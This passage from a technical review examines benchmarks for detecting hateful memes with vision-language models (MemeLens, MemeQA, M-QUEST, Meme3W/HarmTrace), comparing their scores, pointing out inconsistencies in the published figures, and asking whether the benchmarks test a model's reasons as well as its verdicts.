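MemeLens is the largest of these pools. Shahroor and colleagues mapped 38 datasets in nine languages to 20 tasks, including hate, targets, sarcasm and sentiment, and trained one VLM on all of them. After filtering, they had about 178,000 training items and 40,000 test items. The table shows average results across the datasets.

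| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MemeLens | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on each dataset separately | 71.0% | 58.0% |
| Text-only model, trained | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| Image-only model, trained | 63.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 61.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 55.1% | 48.2% |

Pooling datasets seems to help training. MemeLens beat the separately trained models by 4.5 points of macro-F1, although its training also included written explanations, which may account for part of the gain. Shahroor and colleagues also observe that models trained on a single dataset tend to become too specialised. These scores come from separate tasks, so they don't measure whether a model connects a verdict to its reasons.

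Mapping labels also hides some of the conflicts between definitions. Shahroor and colleagues warn that these conflicts make simply mixing datasets unreliable, yet they treat labels such as "not_harmful" and "non-hateful" as equivalent and merge them. The two labels are not equivalent under HarMeme's definition, which counts some memes as harmful but not hateful, possibly including the politician meme.

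MemeLens attaches an explanation to each label, but these explanations are silver labels written by GPT-4.1, averaging about 114 words each. Shahroor and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated GPT-4.1's explanations above 4 out of 5. But GPT-4.1 matched the datasets' own labels only 61.2% of the time in the zero-shot test, so it is a questionable source of reasons for those labels.

### Many questions about one meme

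*MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, has many questions about a small set of memes. The team started with 950 Facebook memes from a 2021 competition on persuasion techniques. For each one, a trained annotator wrote a paragraph explaining how to get from the picture and text to the meme author's intent. The team then turned these paragraphs into 9,031 multiple-choice questions about seven features: visual cues, background knowledge, targets, the meme's action towards its targets, its sentiment towards them, intermediate conclusions, and intent.

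In their main example, an angry woman labelled "Anti-Maskers" appears opposite a cloud-like cat labelled "God". To understand the meme, a model must recognise a template that mocks overreaction, know that COVID-19 can kill, and conclude that the meme criticises people who refuse to wear masks. The questions test these steps separately.

The first version was too easy: Qwen2-VL scored about 90%. The team therefore replaced the wrong options in every question it answered correctly, and repeated this until its score stabilised. They also dropped questions that a text-only model could answer without the meme. The table shows accuracy on the final questions.

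| Question about | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Qwen2-VL-7B, trained | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cues | 73.6% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Background knowledge | 61.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Targets | 55.7% | 54.5% | 65.3% |
| Intermediate conclusions | 58.3% | 69.4% | 77.8% |
| Action towards a target | 59.1% | 60.2% | 92.0% |
| Sentiment towards a target | 63.9% | 59.2% | 87.0% |
| Intent | 59.6% | 85.1% | 97.9% |
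| Average of all 11 question types | 59.6% | 69.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-4o came close to people on background knowledge but was 38 percentage points behind on intent. This suggests that it often had the relevant facts but failed to work out the meme's intent from them. However, the samples are small. The percentages fit a test with 54 background questions, where GPT-4o got three fewer right than people, and 47 intent questions, where it got 18 fewer right. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026 standards.

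The trained Qwen model often confused a meme's tone with its attitude to the target. If the tone was dark, the model tended to classify the meme as hostile to a target the meme supported. In a toxicity test, the same mistake could lead a model to label a meme that defends a group as an attack on it.

Nguyen and colleagues also made a version in which "None of the above" was sometimes the correct answer. On single-answer questions where this option replaced the correct one, the trained model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 67.6%. The model had evidently answered some of the original questions by picking the most plausible option without checking that it was right. A test that asks why a meme is toxic needs a similar option, because no reason is correct for a harmless meme.

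MemeQA has no questions about toxicity, according to De Giorgis and colleagues' table. A model can learn from the dataset that a meme criticises anti-maskers, but not whether the criticism is toxic. Adding a toxicity label to each of the 950 memes would be a fairly small job.

Linking the answers would be harder than the number of questions suggests. Each meme could have at most one question about background knowledge and one directly about intent. After filtering, 287 background questions and 298 intent questions remained. If the filters removed them independently, about 90 memes still have both, with fewer than 20 of those in the test set.

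### The case for separate tests

Researchers may have good reason to keep tests separate, because a single score for the verdict and reasons together is hard to interpret. If a model gets both right on 40% of memes, it may fail on the rest because it misreads the text, doesn't recognise people or misjudges what counts as hate. A narrower test can isolate one of these problems. FBHM, for example, isolates the effect of a meme's target on the verdict.

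Combined scores also accumulate errors in the reference answers. If 90% of the verdict labels and 80% of the reason labels are correct, and the errors are independent, both labels are correct for only 72% of memes, and a perfect model would appear to fail on the other 28%.

These are good arguments for asking separate questions, but the questions can all be about the same meme. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this makes errors easier to trace. If a model misreads the intent, its answer about background knowledge may show why. If it gets the intent right, its other answers can show whether it did so for the wrong reason. Researchers can report a score for each question and also count the memes on which the model answered every question correctly. Once the labels exist, this count takes almost no extra work.

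Separate collections have an advantage for rare features. If a feature appears in 1% of memes, a general benchmark needs about 10,000 memes to include 100 examples. Researchers building a specialised dataset can search for such memes or create them, as FBHM's creators did.

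## When the verdict is right, are the reasons right too?

A model can correctly label a meme hateful and still give a faulty justification. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had four older VLMs classify 500 memes from Hateful Memes and justify each verdict. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but it based its justification on a harmless stock phrase in the caption and ignored the hateful part, a question about a shooting range. LLaVA correctly flagged a meme that attacks feminists, but quoted a phrase that doesn't appear in the meme.

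These examples don't show how often this happens. To measure that, a benchmark has to score whether the verdict and the reason are both right for the same meme, and benchmarks that include reasons often don't. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), for example, provides 1,557 short reasons such as "insult black people", but it grades models' reasons by word overlap with these, separately from the verdicts.

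Two benchmarks from 2026 jointly score a model's toxicity verdict and its other answers about the same meme. M-QUEST pairs a multiple-choice question about a meme's toxicity with one about another feature of the meme. In Meme3W, a model gives a verdict and fills in a record of whom the meme attacks and where the target appears.

### How M-QUEST got its questions

De Giorgis and colleagues chose ten features from earlier research and theory. The table shows how many questions M-QUEST has about each one and what share of the candidate questions human judges approved.

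| Feature | What it covers | Questions | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Abuse, cyberbullying, harm, hate, misogyny or propaganda | 307 | 31% |
| Textual material | Captions and other visible words | 45 | 76% |
| Visual material | People, objects and other things in the picture | 49 | 74% |
| Scene | How those things relate to each other | 44 | 76% |
| Background knowledge | Facts, events or stereotypes a viewer needs | 35 | 56% |
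| Overall intent | What the creator wants to achieve | 35 | 64% |
| Emotion | Faces, gestures and words that convey feeling | 30 | 60% |
| Analogical mapping | A comparison of the form "X is Y" | 28 | 56% |
| Target community | The group under attack, or the intended audience | 20 | 40% |
| Semiotic projection | The part of the meme onto which viewers project themselves | 16 | 32% |

A small open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, did most of the writing:

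1. It looked at 1,000 memes from Hateful Memes and listed facts about one feature at a time, starting with the text and the picture. Each prompt included the facts it had already written, so an early misreading could affect the later ones.
2. It used these facts to write one question per feature for each meme, 10,000 in all. Each question has a correct answer, a plausible wrong answer, an implausible wrong answer and "None of the others", which is never correct.
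3. Fourteen people checked the toxicity questions. For 307 memes, they accepted both the question and its answer. They also accepted 51 questions about something that Qwen3-VL-8B had linked to a meme's toxicity, such as a stereotype.
4. De Giorgis and colleagues then drew 50 questions at random for each of the other nine features, all about the same 307 memes. Approved questions from this draw added 251 to the benchmark.

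The result is 609 questions, of which 307 are about toxicity and 302 are what De Giorgis and colleagues call reasoning questions. Only 51 of the reasoning questions, those from the third step, are about something the VLM had identified as part of the toxicity. The other 251 are about features that may have little to do with why the meme is toxic. Almost half of the 302 are about the text, the picture or the scene, and a model could answer many of those without noticing an attack.

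The low approval rate for target community is probably partly due to its definition, which covers both the group a meme attacks and its intended audience. The 9/11 and Pride meme, for example, attacks gay people and is meant for people who resent them. De Giorgis and colleagues also suggest that the definitions may have caused confusion, and note that target community and semiotic projection often require subjective judgement.

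### The toxicity questions do not ask for a verdict

For the 9/11 and Pride meme, the toxicity question is "This meme's rhetoric targets which group?" The options are climate activists, veterans, the LGBTQ+ community and "None of the others". The wording implies that the meme targets someone, so the model never has to decide whether the meme is toxic.

Classifying a meme seems to be harder than answering M-QUEST's questions about it. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training, classified 63.4% of Hateful Memes test items correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The same model answered 86.64% of M-QUEST's toxicity questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different memes from the same source, but the difference is large. M-QUEST therefore can't measure how often a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

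The second question may also repeat the first. In an example from the judges' interface, a meme portrays Muslim men as sexual predators. The toxicity question asks for the type of stereotype, and its answer is "Islamophobic sexual violence trope". The background knowledge question asks which stereotype the text relies on, and its answer is "Muslims as sexually aggressive". A model that can answer one question can almost certainly answer the other.

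Choosing a reason from a list is also easier than writing one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 94.71% of the multiple-choice reasoning questions correctly. But when Xu and colleagues had three people rate the explanations the model wrote for hateful memes without further training, it scored only 2.14 out of 5 for soundness.

### The results do not add up

De Giorgis and colleagues tested eight open VLMs. Group accuracy is the share of memes for which a model answers both the toxicity question and the reasoning question correctly. The last column shows what group accuracy would be if success on one question were independent of success on the other.

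| Model | All questions | Toxicity | Reasoning | Group accuracy | Toxicity × reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.38% | 86.64% | 94.71% | 83.25% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.63% | 84.36% | 94.71% | 82.26% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.79% | 80.13% | 95.28% | 78.32% | 76.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.29% | 71.98% | 54.68% | 60.59% | 39.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 56.81% | 54.72% | 70.42% | 53.42% | 38.5% |
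| LLaVA-v1.6 | 47.29% | 50.16% | 40.21% | 46.79% | 20.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 22.86% | 22.80% | 17.83% | 18.71% | 4.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 13.23% | 14.65% | 14.68% | 12.31% | 2.2% |

Random guessing would get both questions right on $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 6.25\%$ of memes. A realistic baseline is probably higher, because a model can learn to avoid "None of the others" and can often rule out the implausible answer. Guessing between the remaining two options on each question would get both right on 25% of memes.

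For the best model, pairing the questions adds almost no information. Its group accuracy is only 1.2 points above the product of its separate scores, and those scores, measured on the same memes, limit group accuracy to between 81.4% and 86.6%. A joint score is most useful when both parts are hard, but the reasoning questions were easy for the Qwen models.

Several of the figures are also inconsistent:

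- A model's score on all questions should lie between its toxicity and reasoning scores. For Qwen2.5-VL it is lower than both. Since the benchmark has about as many questions of each kind, it should be about 90.6%. BLIP-2's score is also too low, and InstructBLIP's is too high.
- Pixtral's group accuracy is higher than its reasoning accuracy, although a model can't get both answers right more often than it gets one of them right on the same memes. This could happen if its mistakes were concentrated on memes with several reasoning questions. The same problem affects LLaVA-v1.6 and InstructBLIP.
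- BLIP-2 scored below chance on each kind of question but got both right on almost twice as many memes as guessing would. Nearly all its correct answers would have to fall on the same memes.
- The text of the paper mentions a group accuracy of up to 91.42%, but the highest in its table is 83.25%.

The number of memes used to compute group accuracy is also unclear. De Giorgis and colleagues write that nearly all memes have two questions, but by their own counts at most 231 of the 307 can have a reasoning question. Seven of the eight group scores correspond to whole numbers of memes out of 203. If 203 is the true number, the 1.2 points that pairing adds for Qwen2.5-VL amount to about two memes.

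These errors probably don't change the broad ranking, because the gap between the Qwen models and the rest is large. The differences among the Qwen models are less certain. Scores for single features are even less certain, since one question about semiotic projection changes the score for that feature by more than six percentage points.

### A Qwen model wrote the test

All three Qwen models did better than all five others on questions that a Qwen model had written. Models seem to have an advantage on their own tests. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests and then take them. They divided each model's score by the average of all seven. This ratio was higher on a model's own test than on a test that people had written, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which mainly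 studied machine translation, found that this bias led models to rank themselves first.

*Silencer* attributed most of the effect to wrong reference answers, which accounted for 67% of it in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that writes a wrong answer into a test tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. M-QUEST's human judges should have removed many such errors. Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote the questions, also had lower group accuracy than the two older models in its family, so an advantage on its own questions can't explain how the three rank.

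Qwen2-VL and Pixtral both date from 2024, but Qwen2-VL's group accuracy was 22 points higher. Qwen2-VL may be better at reading memes, or part of the gap between these model families may come from similarities between Qwen2-VL and the model that wrote the questions. A second set of questions written by a model from another company could help separate these explanations.

The selection of memes may also have helped. A meme entered M-QUEST only if people accepted Qwen3-VL-8B's question and answer about its toxicity. Some of the 693 excluded memes were probably harmless, but the model must have misread others. The test therefore has too few memes that confuse a small Qwen model, and those would be the most useful for finding wrong reasons.

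### Could a model pass without seeing the meme?

An image-blind baseline is a model's score when it gets the questions and options without the picture. De Giorgis and colleagues don't report one, although such scores can be high. *MMGist* (2026) found that language models scored 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, without seeing the images. The wording of some questions gave away the answer, and others needed only general knowledge.

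M-QUEST's questions may have the same weakness. Someone who knows that the memes come from a hate-speech dataset could guess that one of them targets LGBTQ+ people rather than climate activists or veterans. A second baseline should add the caption, since the caption of the 9/11 and Pride meme contains the word "gay", which is enough to answer the question without the picture.

A low image-blind score would not prove that models use the relevant part of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open VLMs, among other things, on whether an object appears in a photograph. Without the photograph, all of them fell to near chance. But when the researchers blacked out only the object, Qwen3-VL-32B apparently relied on the surroundings and still answered that the object was there 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the original photographs.

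M-QUEST also scores only the letter a model chooses and ignores the reasoning it writes. According to the paper, models chose an answer before writing their reasoning, so the reasoning could not have influenced the answer. However, the prompt in the appendix puts the reasoning first.

A model with high scores can still misread a meme in its written reasoning. One meme describes camp spaces "just for them", which De Giorgis and colleagues read as ironic criticism of segregation. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the two models with the highest group accuracy, took it as a sign of inclusion. Pixtral and the LLaVA models recognised the exclusion.

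### Meme3W: a record of the target

Li and colleagues' *HarmTrace* introduces Meme3W, a benchmark of 10,662 memes from Hateful Memes, MAMI, PrideMM and Harm-C. Of these, 4,418 are harmful, and about 80% of the harmful ones come from Hateful Memes. Unlike M-QUEST, Meme3W tests the verdict, because the model has to decide whether each meme is harmful.

A full answer has five fields: the verdict, the target's category, the target's name, the exact words that refer to the target, and a box around the target in the picture. The categories are group background (such as race or nationality), religion and caste, gender (including sexual orientation), and health condition. The model must leave the words field empty if the text doesn't mention the target, and the box field empty if the picture doesn't show it. For harmless memes, it must leave all four target fields empty.

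Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B each drafted a record for every meme. Two of five trained graduate students then independently reviewed each meme, starting from the anonymous drafts, and a third helped settle disagreements. Before disagreements were settled, Cohen's kappa was 0.908 for the target category, and agreement on the other three target fields was between 0.81 and 0.83 on measures that don't correct for chance. The team left out memes that attack several categories or no clear category, so the benchmark's memes are somewhat less ambiguous than those moderators see in practice.

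Drafts can influence the people who edit them, so Li and colleagues had annotators label 200 memes without seeing any drafts. The annotators' agreement with the final answers averaged 0.827 over the four target fields, and the models ranked in the same order when scored against these new labels. This is good evidence that the drafts did not determine the main results.

### One wrong field makes the whole record wrong

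Joint Record Accuracy (JRA) is the share of harmful memes for which the verdict and every target field are correct. Let $H$ be the set of harmful memes. For meme $i$, let $l_i$ be the correct verdict and $\hat{l}_i$ the model's verdict. Then

$$\text{JRA} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \mathbf{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i] \prod_{f} \mathbf{1}[S_f(i) \ge \tau_f]$$

where $f$ runs over the four target fields, $S_f(i)$ is the score for a field and $\tau_f$ is the score it needs. Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one failure makes the whole product 0.

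The category must match exactly. The name and the quoted words each need an F1 score of at least 0.7, which allows small differences in wording. The model's box and the correct box need an *intersection over union* (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5. "Woman" and "women" count as the same target, but "Black women" and "women" do not.

The table applies these rules to the 9/11 and Pride meme. The correct record follows a plain reading of the annotation guidelines, and the model's answer is a made-up example.

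| Field | Correct record | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Harmful | Harmful | Pass |
| Category | Gender | Gender | Pass |
| Target | Gay people | Gay people | Pass |
| Words in the text | "gay" | "gay" | Pass |
| Region in the picture | None | Box around the rainbow | Fail |

The picture shows a dog and a rainbow but no gay people, so the last field should be empty. The model identified the target and plausibly connected the rainbow with it, but the record counts as wrong. Quoting "gay get" instead of "gay" would also have failed, because only one of the two quoted words is correct, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

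A low JRA can therefore come from naming the wrong target or from drawing a bad box. Li and colleagues give no human JRA, so it is also unclear how well a person would do. In the check without drafts, agreement with the final answers was 0.900 for the category, 0.797 for the name, 0.808 for the words and 0.803 for the region. If these were the shares of memes on which each field was right, all four would be right on between 31% and 80% of memes. This is only a rough guide, because the agreement measures differ from JRA's rules, but a perfect score is probably unattainable.

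### How often the record is right when the verdict is

Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on 74.88% of the test memes but had a JRA of 47.95%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 75.92% and 28.31%. Li and colleagues treat this difference as a clear gap between judging harm and identifying its target. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because accuracy covers all 1,063 test memes and JRA covers only the 438 harmful ones. JRA also falls when a model misses a harmful meme, so it reflects wrong verdicts as well as wrong reasons.

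The published figures make it possible to separate these problems. If a model makes $E$ wrong verdicts and correctly flags $TP$ harmful memes, its F1 for harmful memes is $2TP/(2TP+E)$. Therefore

$$TP = \frac{F1 \times E}{2(1-F1)}$$

GPT-5.2 made 256 errors and had an F1 of 0.6901, which means it correctly flagged 285 harmful memes. It completed 124 records correctly, which is 28% of all the harmful memes but 44% of the harmful memes it flagged. The table gives the same calculation for other models. The calculation assumes that models named a target only when they called a meme harmful, as the instructions required.

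| Model | Harmful memes flagged | Right target, if flagged | Full record right, if flagged | JRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 86% | 56% | 47.95% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83% | 88% | 47% | 38.81% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86% | 82% | 44% | 38.13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 93% | 44% | 28.31% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 65% | 25% | 17.58% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 61% | 9% | 6.62% |

When the larger models gave the right verdict, they usually named the right target too. GPT-5.2 did so for 93% of the harmful memes it flagged, even though its JRA is one of the lowest among the large models. It lost most of its points on the other fields. Over all harmful memes, it identified the right words in 47% and the right region in 39%. The headline gap therefore makes GPT-5.2 seem to misunderstand whom a meme attacks much more often than it does.

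The small models have a more serious problem. Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong target for about a third of the memes it correctly flagged. The same model had a group accuracy of 78.32% on M-QUEST, where it chose from given options and its own questions had helped select the memes. It does far worse when it has to produce the answer itself on memes selected without its questions.

JRA also doesn't count false alarms, because it leaves out harmless memes. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged about 32% of the 625 harmless test memes and GPT-5.2 about 16%. Gemini's tendency to flag memes raises its JRA, and its false alarms don't lower it. If a harmless meme counts as correct when the model labels it harmless, and a harmful one only when the full record is right, both models get about 60% of all the test memes right. A system that labeled everything harmless would get 59%, so this measure isn't enough by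 itself either.

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest JRA of the general-purpose models and was one of the three that drafted the records. Drafting them may have given it a small advantage, but the other two, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored much lower.

### What HarmTrace training changed

Li and colleagues also trained small models to fill in the record. Gemini 3 Flash first wrote an analysis and a record for each of the 9,066 training memes. The team kept the 6,005 memes whose records matched the human-checked answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on them. During fine-tuning, they weighted errors in the words that name the target ten times as heavily as other errors, because a name is only a few words long and would otherwise hardly affect training.

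In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers for each meme, and training favoured the better ones. HarmTrace rewards the verdict and the record separately, but rewards the record only if the verdict is right. Without that condition, an answer with a wrong verdict and a good record could get the same total reward as one with a correct verdict and a bad record.

The last addition in HarmTrace is an imaginary perfect answer with a score of 1, which is averaged in with the model's real answers. Without it, answers are compared only to each other. If three answers have the right verdict and each scores 0.5 for its record, all three equal the average, and the model learns nothing from them. Adding the perfect answer raises the average to 0.625, so all three real answers fall below it and training discourages them.

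| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | JRA |
|---|---|
| None | 17.58% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.15% |
| With extra weight on the target's name | 45.89% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning added | 49.09% |
| With separate rewards | 50.91% |
| With the imaginary perfect answer (full HarmTrace) | 52.51% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain. Much of the original difficulty may therefore have been in learning the format and the annotators' conventions, such as when to leave a field empty. The last two steps together add 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.9, so their benefit could be very small.

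The training improved more than the format. By the same calculation as before, the share of flagged memes for which the model named the right target rose from 65% to 86%. Verdict accuracy also rose, from 73.75% to 80.15%. InternVL3-8B improved even more, from a JRA of 6.62% to 49.09%. But the training and test memes come from the same four collections, so these results don't show how the models would do on memes from elsewhere.

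The trained Qwen model completed 27% of the records for health conditions correctly, compared with 56% to 62% for the other categories. The health category is unusually broad, as it includes disabled people and people with diseases, but also vaccination and public-health measures.

In one of the model's mistakes, the text of a meme mentions a man and uses "dishwasher" as an insult for the woman in the picture. The model correctly called the meme harmful and chose the category "gender", but named the man as the target. A test of only the verdict and category would have marked this answer fully correct. In another meme, the text attacks a girl who isn't in the picture, but the model named the Black man in the picture as the target. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may rely too much on either the text or the picture when the two don't match directly.

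### No results yet for the newest models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results on M-QUEST or Meme3W for models newer than those in the original papers. Xu and colleagues cite M-QUEST in September 2026 but don't use it. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on 354 memes from HarMeme and concludes that they do not fully solve the task. But the prompt let the models answer only 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), so they gave no reasons to check.

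The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on Meme3W than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. M-QUEST has less room for improvement, since small open models already answer about 95% of its reasoning questions correctly.

### What a correct record leaves out

A complete Meme3W record for the 9/11 and Pride meme would contain a verdict, "gender", "gay people", the word "gay" and an empty field. It would not mention that the meme presents homosexuality as worse than a mass killing, which is why it is hateful. Li and colleagues have models write an analysis before the record, but they don't score the analysis.

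The record has no fields for entity roles, background knowledge or emotion. It therefore can't show that the meme casts the dead of 9/11 as victims denied their due, or capture the author's contempt, and a model can complete it without showing that it knows what Pride Month is. M-QUEST covers background knowledge and emotion, but in separate questions, and its features don't include roles such as hero or villain.

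These omissions matter because different attacks on the same group can have the same record. Suppose a second meme uses the word "gay" to claim that gay people are a danger to children, again without showing any gay people. Its record would be the same as the 9/11 meme's, but a moderator would have to explain the two decisions differently. A model could complete both records by noticing a hostile tone and the name of a group, without understanding either accusation.
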